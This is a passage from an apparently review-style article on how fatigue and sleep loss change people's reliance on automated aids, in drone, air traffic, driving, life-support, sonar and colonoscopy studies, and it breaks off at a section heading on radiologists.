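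The 2016 paper's summary is simpler. Wohleber and colleagues report that reliance decreased with time, whatever the aid's reliability. Figliè and colleagues cite that paper among the evidence that harder tasks lead to stronger over-reliance, but its summary does not support that reading, at least for people who are getting tired. In *Dangerous intersections?* (2019), Matthews, Neubauer and colleagues write more cautiously that passive fatigue impairs drone operators' use of automation.

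Oddly, dependence decreased on the harder of the two tasks. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people classifying shapes sought help from automation more often, and followed it more, when the shapes were difficult. A tired student looking at nearly identical tanks should have had a similar reason to defer to the aid, but something about the long session evidently outweighed it.

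"Under-dependence" here means only that the acceptance rate was lower than the aid's reliability, which isn't always a mistake. A student who ignored the aid and judged tanks correctly 75% of the time would agree with the 60% aid on 55% of the images (0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40), if her errors were unrelated to the aid's. She would be slightly under-dependent by this measure, but right to ignore an aid less accurate than she is. With the 86.7% aid, she would agree on about 68% of the images and would be ignoring advice better than her own judgment. The fall in dependence on the better aid is therefore the more worrying result, even though it was smaller.

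### Accuracy over the two hours

Wohleber and colleagues compared accuracy in each later 15-minute period with accuracy in the first. The figures below are changes in accuracy, measured in standard deviations, so a negative number means students did worse than at the start.

| Task and aid | 15–30 min | 30–45 | 45–60 | 60–75 | 75–90 | 90–105 | 105–120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols, 86.7% aid | −0.49 | 0.37 | −0.81 | −0.07 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
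| Symbols, 60% aid | −0.95 | −0.28 | −1.05 | −0.40 | −0.10 | −0.39 | 0.11 |
| Tanks, 86.7% aid | −0.79 | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.47 | −1.02 | −0.37 | 0.12 |
| Tanks, 60% aid | −0.29 | 0.05 | −0.62 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.99 | 0.17 |

In the tank task, accuracy was worst in the second hour, particularly with the 60% aid, and then recovered completely in the last 15 minutes. In ordinary vigilance experiments, most of the decline comes within 20 or 30 minutes. Wohleber and colleagues suggest that the light workload drained attentional resources slowly, so performance on the harder task began to decline only after about an hour.

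Some of the dips may have occurred because certain batches of images were harder. Each student saw only seven to nine images of each type in a quarter of an hour, and both groups sometimes got worse together. Tank accuracy fell by almost exactly the same amount in both groups between 75 and 90 minutes, and symbol accuracy dropped in both between 45 and 60. Harder batches could explain these shared drops if everyone saw the images in the same order. They would not explain the very large drop with the 60% aid between 90 and 105 minutes, which the other group hardly shared. Fatigue or a run of misleading recommendations could have caused that drop. Wohleber and colleagues acknowledge that the aid's reliability varied somewhat from block to block.

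### Did tired students drop the aid?

Wohleber and colleagues found the decline surprising, since relying on the aid looks like a good way to save energy on a difficult task. They propose task-shedding as the explanation, meaning that students experienced evaluating the aid as one more job on top of the images and increasingly ignored it as they tired, although this made their performance worse. Matthews, a co-author, puts a question mark after "task-shedding" in his slides.

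Two results favour this explanation. The 60% aid created more work, and students abandoned it faster, as expected if they were trying to reduce their workload. They also dropped other parts of the job, leaving more images unopened in both tasks after about 45 minutes.

But a student who only wanted to save effort could more easily have confirmed every recommendation without looking, since a student who ignores the aid still has to tell the tanks apart. The aid was also hard to ignore in the tank task, because its red squares were on the picture and the student had to judge whether they were in the right places. Task-shedding therefore works as an explanation only if students still cared about getting the answer right. A student who has stopped caring should confirm blindly, but one who still cares may prefer to take a quick look herself, as the cost model with three options illustrates for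 moderate fatigue.

Unopened images could also have lowered the acceptance rate directly. If Wohleber and colleagues counted every image that arrived, one unopened image out of eight would take 12.5 percentage points off a student's rate for that 15-minute period. This can't fully explain the results, however, because neglect rose about equally in the two groups, while dependence on the tank aid fell faster in one. Students also neglected more symbol images over time, but their dependence on the aid for that task did not clearly fall.

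Learning is a more serious alternative to the fatigue explanation. People who keep seeing an aid make mistakes should rely on it less over time, and sooner when it makes three times as many. That fits the steeper fall in acceptance with the 60% aid, but it fits the 86.7% aid less well, since more experience of an aid that is usually right should keep acceptance high. Students may have remembered its few failures better than its many successes, or practice may have made them confident enough to overrule it. Their poor accuracy for much of the second hour suggests any such confidence was misplaced.

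The questionnaires did not help to decide between these explanations. Wohleber and colleagues found that engagement, distress and worry did not predict how often students followed the aid in the second hour, in either task. The least engaged students should have followed the aid most if disengaged people save effort by accepting advice, and least if they stop using the aid.

This is weak evidence against a simple link between passive fatigue and dependence. The students rated their state only once, for the last ten minutes of the mission, when accuracy had recovered. The researchers compared that rating with behaviour averaged over an hour. A fatigue effect of about the same size in everyone would also produce no correlation.

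Less engaged students did leave more symbol images unopened, which suggests that they neglected the work before they changed how they used the aid. Wohleber and colleagues also write that distressed students neglected more images, but the coefficients in their table have the opposite sign, so that result is uncertain.

### The last quarter of an hour

Students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. Wohleber and colleagues think this prompted a final burst of effort, which other researchers have seen in vigilance experiments when participants know the end is near. If so, the students were still able to do the job throughout the second hour but had been putting in less effort. Hockey's view of fatigue as a change in willingness explains this more easily than simple depletion does, although extra effort might also briefly make up for depleted resources.

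Dependence on the tank aid did not recover along with accuracy. Because the tank task had only two answers, this combination says something about which recommendations the students rejected. As in the illustration with sixty decisions, r is the aid's reliability, and a and b are the shares of right and wrong recommendations that people accept. Suppose that between two periods the acceptance rate falls by x percentage points and accuracy falls by y. Then

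fall in a = (x + y) ÷ 2r

fall in b = (x − y) ÷ 2(1 − r).

In the last 15 minutes, accuracy was about where it had started, so y was close to zero. If acceptance had fallen by 10 points (an invented figure), students with the 86.7% aid would have accepted about 6 points fewer of the good recommendations and 38 points fewer of the bad ones. With the 60% aid, the falls would have been about 8 and 13 points. In both cases, students would have rejected more good advice than at the start, but they would also have caught more of the aid's mistakes.

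The pattern could have been quite different in the previous half hour. When accuracy falls by more than the acceptance rate does (y > x), b rises. With the 60% aid, tank accuracy between 90 and 105 minutes was almost two standard deviations below its starting level, so students may well have been accepting more of the aid's mistakes then, even though they were following it less overall. Commission errors could therefore have risen and then fallen while the acceptance rate steadily declined.

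These inferences assume that reliability stayed the same and that timed-out images did not distort the percentages. A separate count of accepted mistakes would be better evidence, but there would be little data for the 86.7% aid, which made only about one mistake per task every 15 minutes.

The experiment does not establish whether fatigue caused the decline in dependence on the aid, because it had no comparison group that stayed fresh. Over the two hours, fatigue could have built up, but practice, familiarity with the aid, the images and how close participants were to finishing also changed. Researchers could separate some of these factors by giving half the participants a long rest after the first hour, or by showing the second hour's images first to another group. If dependence on the aid recovered after the rest, fatigue would be the likely cause of the decline.

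The participants were also psychology students, about 20 years old on average, who took part for course credit. Authorising a strike on the wrong tank did no real harm. Professionals might keep checking for longer, or they might have learned on quiet shifts how little they can check without consequences. Wohleber and colleagues could not have tested experienced operators of this kind of system because no military had put one into service at the time.

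### Failures that nobody announces

A more recent experiment, which used a different measure, points towards greater dependence. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students do three 30-minute sessions of simulated air traffic control, with breaks of about five minutes between them. The automation helped prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft would come too close. It dealt correctly with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed six, which the student had to find and resolve. For half the students, the automation changed an aircraft's altitude itself, while for the other half it only highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths.

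The simulation paused every three minutes so that students could rate their fatigue, workload, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. This let the researchers compare each student with herself at other times, which was not possible with Wohleber's single questionnaire at the end. When a student's fatigue was one point above her own average, her odds of resolving a conflict that the automation had missed were lower by a factor of 1.40. A student who would otherwise resolve 70% of these conflicts would resolve about 62%. Students who were more tired than the rest of the sample also resolved fewer.

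A tired student may miss these conflicts because she is complacent and leaves the job to the automation, or because she is worse at spotting conflicts with or without it. Griffiths and colleagues did not include a group that worked for as long without automation, which would have helped to separate these explanations. The students' trust ratings don't suggest complacency. Students caught more of the conflicts that the automation missed when they trusted it more than usual, perhaps because they had learned where it tended to fail.

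It is also unclear whether the fatigue was active or passive. Higher workload went with higher fatigue and, like fatigue, predicted missed conflicts, by a factor of 1.75 for each point above a person's own average. That looks more like active fatigue. Engagement, the best marker of passive fatigue, had no overall effect, though among students whose automation resolved conflicts itself, the more engaged ones reacted faster. The fatigue result may not be very stable. In an earlier experiment by the same team, a rise in fatigue made the least tired people respond faster, but the new experiment did not reproduce this.

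### Drivers who could switch the automation on

Automation was always present in the drone and air traffic experiments, but in *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving* (2012), Catherine Neubauer and her colleagues let some drivers choose whether to use it. During a monotonous 35-minute drive, one group could hand the car over to full automation for five minutes at a time, while the other drove manually throughout. In the last five minutes nobody could use the automation, and an emergency tested how quickly drivers reacted.

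Matthews gives the total as 184 drivers, of whom 93 had the option. Having the option did not protect drivers from fatigue or stress. Those who had it were also slower to start steering in the emergency, although more than half of them had driven manually throughout. The researchers suggest that the option may have been distracting. Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues had already concluded from three simulator studies that control over the automation does not reduce fatigue (*Simulator Methodologies for Investigating Fatigue and Stress in the Automated Vehicle*, 2010).

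Accounts of this experiment differ on which drivers switched the automation on. According to the abstract of the 2012 article, drivers who were fatigued before the drive were more likely to choose it. But in slides from 2017, Matthews, one of the article's authors, writes that "pre-drive subjective engagement predicts greater automation use". These statements are nearly opposite, because Matthews treats low engagement as the core of fatigue.

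The slide may contain an error. An older set of slides by Matthews has the same wording, but the later slide could just be a copy. The 2019 drone article, which he co-wrote, also cites the driving experiment as evidence that fatigued drivers are more likely to turn automation on. The abstract is therefore probably more reliable than the slide, but the discrepancy is unresolved, and the direction of this result is less certain than later citations imply.

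Even if the abstract is right, the finding concerns fatigue that drivers had before the drive, perhaps from poor sleep or a long day. It does not show that they turned to automation more as the monotonous drive tired them, which would be the closer parallel to Wohleber's result.

Drivers who used the automation ended up more distressed than those who didn't. Matthews wonders whether this could become a vicious cycle, in which tired drivers turn on the automation and then feel worse. However, the drivers chose whether to use it, so people already prone to distress may have been more likely to choose it. Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues found some support for this idea in *Individual differences and automation choice in simulated driving*, which used the same design and measured five personality traits related to driving. Drivers who generally tire easily reported more fatigue and stress,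 especially if they used the automation.

### Handing over a task and accepting advice

If the abstract is right that tired drivers turn automation on more, that would not contradict the drone experiment, because handing over a task saves far more effort than accepting a recommendation. By Saxby and colleagues' estimate for interstate highway driving, five minutes of automation would spare the driver about 170 adjustments of speed and steering, and would take a single decision. A drone operator who accepts a recommendation saves one look at one picture, and only if she accepts it without checking. If she feels obliged to check, the aid may save her no effort.

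How dependent a person appears also varies with what happens when they do nothing. In the air traffic experiment, a student who stopped watching left the automation's failures uncorrected, which counts as greater dependence. In the drone experiment, the same lapse made an image time out, which does not count as greater dependence. A person who becomes steadily more passive could therefore seem more and more dependent on one system and less and less dependent on another.

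| Decision | How a tired person can save effort | Effect on measured dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to switch on automatic driving | Switch it on and stop steering | Rises |
| Whether to confirm a recommendation | Confirm without looking | Rises |
| Whether to confirm a recommendation | Judge at a glance and disregard the aid | Falls |
| Whether to open an image when the aid waits for consent | Leave it unopened | Falls, if unopened images count |
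| Whether to watch for unannounced failures | Stop watching | Rises |

Research on AI systems also suggests that people treat asking for advice and relying on it as separate decisions. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), whether people asked for advice seemed to depend more on what they believed AI could do on the task, while whether they relied on the advice may have depended more on how they judged it at that moment. People who often used generative AI in daily life were no more likely than others to ask for its help with a new task, but they may have been more willing to rely on that help once they had it.

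Delegating a task to a system can also require more confidence in it than taking its advice does. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that people were more likely to refuse an AI adviser altogether when they were considering letting it act for them than when they only wanted its advice on the same task. No measurement showed that participants were tired. Tired people might be less reluctant to delegate, since delegation saves the most effort. If so, fatigue would increase delegation while leaving acceptance of advice unchanged or even reducing it.

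### AI advice over repeated decisions

Experiments with newer AI systems have begun to follow people over several rounds, but they have mostly studied learning rather than fatigue. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos and could either watch the relevant part or ask an AI assistant. Over three rounds, the number who asked the assistant rose by 15% for short videos and 17% for long ones. This trend is the opposite of that in Wohleber's tank task.

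The measure resembles switching on automation more than confirming a recommendation, because asking the assistant replaced watching the video. People may also have learned in the first round how much time it saved. Some people still checked the video after asking the assistant. For short videos, this happened in 7.9% of answers when the assistant was helpful and 15.7% when it was deceptive. Three rounds of questions do not test passive fatigue, but the result shows that dependence can grow with repetition before people have had time to tire of the task.

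To detect fatigue, a study would need to record each decision and whether the advice was right. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a suitable format. Clinicians, most of them nurses, accepted or rejected an AI system's recommendations for 21 fictional patients in a row, and the researchers knew in advance which recommendations were correct. Researchers can use this format to track accepted mistakes and rejected good advice separately, which they cannot do with the acceptance rates from the drone experiment. But the patients came in one of two fixed orders, so a change late in the series could reflect the later cases rather than the clinicians' state. Random orders and a much longer session would be better for studying fatigue.

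*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated decisions. This matters in practice because some want to use such measures as alarms. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking how people's acceptance rates shift with fatigue when they oversee AI agents, and whether they spend less time on each review while approving just as much. The second signal would detect someone who has started approving actions without checking them. But an alarm that responded only to rising acceptance would have missed the students in the tank task, who became less engaged and often less accurate while following the aid less.

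## Sleep-loss experiments with automated aids

Tiredness from sleep loss is a useful comparison, although it is neither active nor passive fatigue. The overload and monotony experiments could not separate fatigue from the workload meant to cause it, but sleep-loss researchers can give people the same work and the same aid both when they are rested and when they are exhausted. Some sleep-loss experiments also measure checking and commission errors directly, whereas Lin and Wohleber relied mainly on acceptance rates.

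However, a person working at 5 a.m. after a night without sleep is also near the low point of the body's daily rhythm. Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, cite a meta-analysis in which sleep deprivation impaired performance about three times as much at night as by day. Several hours of night work may also add task-induced fatigue.

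### What earlier night-work experiments suggested

Sleep loss impairs performance most on simple, dull tasks. Sleep-deprived people can often still manage complex, interesting tasks, apparently because the interest keeps them alert and they try harder. But they do worse when something unexpected happens or they have to revise a plan. The first mistake by a usually accurate aid is unexpected, so a sleepy person might well miss it.

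In *Effects of Sleep-Deprivation and User-Interface on Complex Performance*, Hockey and colleagues (1998) had 16 people run a simplified, automated life-support system after a normal night and after a night without sleep. Each person used two control panels, one that gave access to the system only at times the computer had scheduled and one that gave access whenever the person wanted.

Sleep loss did not affect performance on the main task, but people reported more effort, and effort rose most where they protected their performance best. They also changed their strategies and did worse on side tasks, such as responding to alarms, though only with the computer-scheduled panel. Hockey's compensatory control model predicts this pattern.

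Sauer, Hockey and colleagues followed this in 2003 with a simulation of occasional night work. Together, the experiments suggested that sleepy operators can maintain their performance on the main task but sample less information and choose less demanding strategies. If the same pattern holds with automated aids, sleepy people will probably check recommendations less and accept more wrong ones.

The opposite prediction was also reasonable, because other researchers had found that people take fewer risks after up to 36 hours without sleep, and a cautious person might check an aid more. With the two control panels, people changed their strategies only when they could not choose when to look at the system, so an operator who can open the data at any time may not cut back on checking in the same way.

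### One wrong diagnosis, by day and by night

In 2011, researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology reported an experiment testing these predictions. They had 32 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system with five subsystems that normally ran by themselves. When a fault set off an alarm, the student had to find the cause, send the right repair order and control the affected subsystem by hand for the minute the repair took. Every student had four hours of training and passed a test of finding faults without help.

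For half the students, the aid only diagnosed the fault, while for the other half it also carried out the repair and the manual control once the student confirmed. The screen hid the tank levels, flow readings and graphs, and clicking on one showed it for ten seconds. The researchers could therefore record which readings each student opened before sending a repair order, and count how many of those needed to verify the diagnosis were among them. They had told the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnoses.

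Each student worked once from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and once, after more than 20 hours awake, from 4 to 8 a.m. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students did the night session first. Each session had five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each, and students had the aid in the middle three. The aid gave each student one wrong diagnosis, at the end of the fourth block of the second session, after 36 correct ones over the two sessions.

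Students were sleepier at night, with an average rating of 4.7 out of 7 compared with 2.4 by day, but they checked the aid more at night.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Needed readings opened before the first repair order | 92% | 97% |
| Time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The extra three seconds may not reflect more careful checking, because a sleepy person may take longer to think. The share of readings opened is better evidence of checking, but it rose by only five percentage points, which seems too little to explain such a large difference in commission errors.

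The records of the 16 students who met the wrong diagnosis by day help explain this. The seven who followed it had opened an average of 75.5% of the needed readings during the session, compared with 94.9% for the nine who caught it. The seven had also checked less as the session went on. When the wrong diagnosis came, they opened 61.5% of the needed readings, while the other nine opened all of them. So the daytime average hid a group of students who had become complacent, whereas checking stayed high at night. The version of the aid made no reliable difference to checking or commission errors.

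The first two rows of the table compare the same 32 people in both states, but the third compares two different groups because each student received the wrong diagnosis only once. If time of day made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1 would occur about 3.7% of the time (two-sided Fisher exact test, p ≈ 0.037). The p-value would have been about 0.11 if one more student had followed the aid at night, or about 0.08 if one fewer had followed it by day. The result therefore depends on a few people and a single wrong diagnosis, and it might have been different if the error had been easier or harder to detect.

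The experiment also provides some evidence about task-induced fatigue. Students worked with the aid for two hours per session. Average checking did not change reliably during sessions, by day or by night, but some daytime students checked less and less. They may have learned that the aid was always right, or the quiet work may have caused passive fatigue. The researchers did not measure task engagement, so they could not tell which explanation was correct. If passive fatigue was partly responsible, the daytime comparison group was not entirely free of fatigue.

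### What the extra checking cost

The additional checking took effort, and students rated both their effort and their workload higher at night. Short sleep did not raise rated workload on the N-back task that Rivas-Vidal and colleagues used, so the increase here may have come from the extra checking rather than from sleepiness.

Students also did worse on one side task, which required them to click on an icon as fast as possible when it appeared, about twice a minute. By day, they responded faster with the aid than without it (1.91 seconds compared with 2.01). At night, their responses slowed as the session went on, even while they had the aid. But they did no worse at night on a second side task, recording the carbon dioxide level every minute. This partly supports Hockey's model, though the students protected their checking as well as their main task.

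How well students returned to manual work at night depended on which version of the aid they had used. Students whose aid carried out the repairs found faults as fast at night as by day while they had the aid. Those whose aid only gave a diagnosis were slower at night at first but improved. In the final block, when everyone worked without the aid, students who had used the more automated version had much more trouble at night than by day, while the others had no extra trouble at night. The evidence for this difference is borderline, with a p-value of .05 for the time taken to find faults and a weaker result for keeping oxygen within its limits.

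This problem differs from over-dependence. The students with the more automated aid checked its diagnoses as thoroughly as the others did, but they had less practice that night at doing the work themselves. A highly automated aid may therefore be the best support on a night shift while it works, but leave the operator worst prepared if it shuts down.

### Why sleepy people might check more

The Berlin researchers suggest that students knew they were more likely to make mistakes at night and so became more careful. They also suggest that checking gave students something active to do, which helped them fight sleepiness.

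The instructions may also have contributed. The researchers had told students to verify the diagnoses, so checking was part of the main task, which people under strain try to protect. That would explain why checking did not fall at night, but not why it rose.

If people check to stay awake, they probably do so mainly when they have time to spare. The Berlin students had a fault every six or seven minutes plus some small side tasks, whereas Lin's busiest drone operators had far more to do. *Sleep loss and high task demand lead to fast and sloppy decision-making* (2021), a conference talk on a visual search task, reports that decisions suffered most when people were both short of sleep and under high mental load. Extra checking could easily disappear under those conditions, so the Berlin result doesn't show that people would keep it up on a busy night shift.

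A newer experiment at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) adds a human colleague. DLR's *How working in a windowless basement with artificial intelligence could make aviation safer* is a participant's account of working from 3 to 7 a.m. and again after a night's sleep. Two people monitored a simulated production line and diagnosed its malfunctions, helped by scripted suggestions that they believed came from an AI operator. The participant recalls getting noticeably worse with each hour, but also recalls finding, at about 5:30 a.m., a better solution than those the computer and the other person had considered. This is one person's anecdote, but it fits the idea that sleepy people can still question an aid's advice.

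### Checking more without catching more

Clegg and colleagues used the same life-support simulation to test whether time of day alone could increase checking. Some of the 49 participants worked at 5 a.m. and others at 5 p.m., and none had to stay up all night. The 5 a.m. group had probably lost some sleep, but far less than the Berlin students.

The aid gave correct diagnoses at first, then a wrong one with the wrong steps for managing the fault. Before this failure, the 5 a.m. group checked the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often than the 5 p.m. group did. The 5 a.m. group also took more steps to verify the wrong diagnosis than the correct one just before it, while the 5 p.m. group did not. This resembles the Berlin result, although the difference between the two groups' responses to the failure was not quite statistically significant (p = .08).

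But the additional steps did not improve diagnoses. Averaged over both groups, 89% of repair orders were correct when the aid was right and 17% when it was wrong, with no reliable difference between morning and afternoon. In the next block, participants had no aid, and 66% of their repair orders were correct. They had more practice by then, but a wrong diagnosis from the aid still seems to have been worse than none. Clegg and colleagues write that the more active monitoring helped the 5 a.m. group on the first failure, but these figures show no benefit.

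Training is a likely reason for the difference between the two experiments. Clegg's participants learned the simulation in under an hour and returned two or three days later, while the Berlin students had four hours of training and had to pass a test. Extra checking protects only people who understand the readings, because a novice can open all the right ones and still not see that they contradict the aid.

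The participants also did a second task, in which they tracked a target, managed fuel, answered radio messages and watched for warning lights. They did most of this as well at 5 a.m. as in the afternoon. The clear exception was a red warning light, which they detected 85% of the time in the afternoon and 64% of the time at 5 a.m. The drop appeared only when the tracking was difficult. Earlier participants had rated watching the lights as boring and unimportant, so tired people may have neglected it. An operator who sees checking an aid the same way could become complacent.

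### A night of searching sonar images

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, analysed data from 36 military personnel with training and experience in finding threats in sonar images of the sea floor. In each session, participants scrolled through a long scan that contained five objects of the main target type and five of two other types. An automatic system drew dashed circles around objects that might be the main type, and participants accepted or rejected each cue. They then marked what they had found and rated their confidence.

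Participants completed four sessions, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day, and stayed awake throughout. Everyone did one of the first two sessions without cues and the other three sessions with them. In the table, "rested" combines the cued results from the first two sessions. The share of correct cues accepted is calculated from the share rejected.

| Sessions with cues | Rested | 12:30 a.m. | 7 a.m. next day |
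|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness (1–9) | about 4 | 6.4 | 8.1 |
| Time to finish | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min |
| Main targets found | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| False alarm rate | 82.1% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Right cues accepted | 78.3% | 82.6% | 80.6% |
| Wrong cues accepted | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Trust in the cues (1–7) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Accuracy of confidence (0.5 = chance) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

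The false alarm rates look high because of how Smith and colleagues calculated them. Participants earned a correct rejection only by identifying another type of target or rejecting a wrong cue, so the rate leaves out the rocks and debris they correctly ignored. It is useful for comparing sessions, but a rate of four-fifths does not mean that participants mistook four-fifths of the rocks and debris for threats.

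The acceptance of cues is more informative. For security reasons, Smith and colleagues could not disclose the system's reliability, so an overall acceptance rate would have meant little. They therefore reported right and wrong cues separately, counting only cues that participants had seen. Participants accepted about a quarter of the wrong cues (over-dependence) and did not accept about a fifth of the right ones (under-dependence). Neither share rose after a night without sleep.

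Smith and colleagues conclude that fatigue did not change how people used the cues. The evidence is good for correct cues but much weaker for incorrect ones. They used Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data would be with and without a change. For correct cues, the data were almost ten times as likely without a change. For incorrect cues, the ratio was 1.01, so the data were about equally likely either way.

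Practice also complicates the results because it increased with time awake. Participants who had cues in their first session, at 7 a.m., accepted 30.9% of the wrong ones. Those who first had cues at 6 p.m., after a session without them, accepted 22.7%. These were different people and the difference was not reliable, but it suggests that most of the improvement came before anyone had missed a night's sleep. The share of wrong cues accepted barely changed from 6 p.m. to the next morning. The false alarm rate followed a similar pattern, falling from 87.1% in the first session to 77.1% in the second. Fatigue may have made people worse while practice made them better, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

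The study also cannot show whether the cues protected tired people, because nobody worked without cues at night. The cues gave no clear benefit to rested participants, who found 78.7% of the main targets without them. In an earlier experiment by the same team, people performed well without cues after a similar time awake. Smith and colleagues therefore credit experience and learning rather than the cues.

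Participants in the sonar experiment finished half an hour sooner on the last morning than when they were rested, possibly because of practice or a wish to go home. In the Berlin study, by contrast, tired students took longer over each diagnosis. The sonar participants showed no sign of compensating for sleep loss by taking more time, but their accuracy did not noticeably decline.

Participants did get worse at judging their own accuracy. The last row of the table gives roughly the chance that a participant was more confident in a randomly chosen correct detection than in a randomly chosen false alarm. That chance fell because participants became more confident in their false alarms, while their confidence in correct detections stayed the same. This could undermine the caution that the Berlin researchers describe, because a tired person who feels sure of a mistake has no reason to check again.

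Participants' trust in the cues also declined, but they accepted the cues about as often as before. Lin and Ranes likewise found that trust ratings predicted behaviour poorly. The decline in trust may not be due to sleep loss, because participants had also seen more of the system's mistakes by the end.

### Trust after a long duty day

Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, report that the effect of fatigue on trust depended on the accuracy of the aid. They tested 22 US Army drone operators in the evening, after duty days of more than 12 hours. The operators had not gone without sleep, so their fatigue probably came from both work and time awake. During a one-hour simulated mission, a system alerted them to possible armoured vehicles, and they had to confirm or deny that a vehicle was there. The system was 90% accurate for half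 the operators and 70% accurate for the other half.

The more accurate system received higher trust scores, and the gap grew with fatigue, from 0.41 points among the least fatigued operators to 1.38 in the middle group and 5.02 among the most fatigued. Wilson and colleagues conclude that tired operators give more weight to a system's accuracy when deciding how much to trust it. If behaviour followed trust, fatigue would make operators depend more on a good aid and less on a poor one.

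The evidence for this is thin. Dividing 22 people by two levels of accuracy and three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four per group on average. The researchers also didn't control fatigue but had operators report it after the mission, so a frustrating mission with a poor aid could have made people feel tired. Two standard trust questionnaires showed no overall difference between the systems, although the experiment was meant to make people trust one more than the other.

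Wilson and colleagues see a parallel with Wohleber's drone experiment, but the students in that experiment came to depend less even on the better aid, whereas growing trust in an accurate system would have led them to depend on it more. Wilson and colleagues recorded how operators used the alerts, but their results on fatigue cover only trust, so they do not show whether tired operators accepted more false alerts or checked them more carefully.

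## Evidence from workplaces, roads and surveys

Laboratory participants usually work for an hour or two on a simulation they have just learned, and nobody is harmed if they miss a mistake. People who use automated aids at work do so for months or years, and their errors can injure someone. Some reviews of clinical AI are written as though researchers already knew how fatigue affects dependence on automation in such settings.

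### Where the end-of-shift claim comes from

Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) write in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that people are least likely to catch an imperfect aid's errors when the aid has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of their shift. Drukker, Chen and colleagues (2023) write in *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* that overload, complexity and fatigue worsen automation complacency.

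Challen and colleagues cite one source for this, Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. The flight-simulation experiments central to that review support the first two conditions. But participants worked in half-hour sessions, and the researchers did not compare fresh people with people finishing a day's work, so the experiments provide no data about the end of a shift.

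The closest laboratory test, published a year after the review, suggests the opposite. The Berlin students checked their aid more at night than by day. Challen and colleagues do not cite that experiment.

In the article by Drukker and colleagues, the sentence about fatigue has no citation. The references before and after it support more general points about losing awareness of what the automation is doing and about errors of omission and commission. Drukker and colleagues recommend measuring complacency in controlled experiments where researchers know the right answers.

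A brief from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant over time if an AI model rarely makes errors, and calls this a vigilance decrement. But this decline need not happen within a shift. A clinician who has learned over several months that an aid is nearly always right may be just as complacent in the first hour of a shift as in the last.

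The end-of-shift claim may still be true. Testing it requires data from clinicians at different points in their working day.

### Colonoscopies early and late in the day

Some of the most relevant data come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor withdraws a camera through the bowel while looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A computer-aided detection system marks suspicious spots on the live video. Hospitals track the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

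*Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026) compared the first three procedures of a doctor's day with the fourth to seventh, using 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal. *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the early and late parts of each morning and afternoon, using 1,780 colonoscopies from two randomised trials in Wuhan. Some of the Wuhan doctors had a detection aid, some had software that monitored how fast they withdrew the camera, and some had both.

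| Hospital and type of help | Detection rate, early | Detection rate, late |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, no aid | 39.4% | 40.9% |
| Montreal, detection aid | 49.9% | 39.9% |
| Wuhan, no aid | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Wuhan, detection aid only | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Wuhan, speed monitor only | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Wuhan, both | 27.8% | 35.4% |

The two teams drew nearly opposite conclusions. Huang and colleagues concluded that the aid's benefit disappears later in the day. Lu and colleagues pooled all the assisted groups, found that their detection rate barely changed (23.0% early and 22.1% late), and concluded that AI helps most in late sessions. The summary at the top of their article reverses the direction of the change in the unassisted group, but the results are clear.

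The results for the detection aid are more similar than these conclusions suggest. In both cities, doctors who had only that aid had an adenoma detection rate about 10 percentage points lower later on, although the Wuhan decline was not statistically significant (p = .08). The studies differ mainly in their results for doctors without any help, whose detection rate stayed level in Montreal but fell by more than half in Wuhan, to 15 of 263 procedures.

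In Wuhan, the groups with the speed monitor kept the pooled rate from falling. Hurrying may therefore have been part of the problem late in a session. A detection aid can only mark what the camera shows, so it can't help with parts of the bowel that a rushed doctor skips.

In Montreal, the aid's advantage fell from 10.5 points early in the day to −1.0 later, a change of 11.5 points. The published confidence intervals suggest a margin of error of about 12 points either way on that change, so the data are barely compatible with no change.

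Neither team measured fatigue or recorded how doctors responded to the aid's marks. A lower adenoma detection rate could therefore mean that tired doctors ignored the marks (under-dependence) or that they left the searching to the aid and moved the camera less carefully (over-dependence).

Time of day is also an unreliable proxy for fatigue. *Colonoscopic polyp detection rate is stable throughout the workday* reports no decline in detection, even in evening sessions without AI, and describes earlier findings as inconsistent. *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis*, a study of two doctors, found that adenoma detection rose with AI in both the morning and the afternoon, but the increases were not statistically significant. It recommends that future studies measure doctors' fatigue with objective tools.

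### Radiologists and known errors

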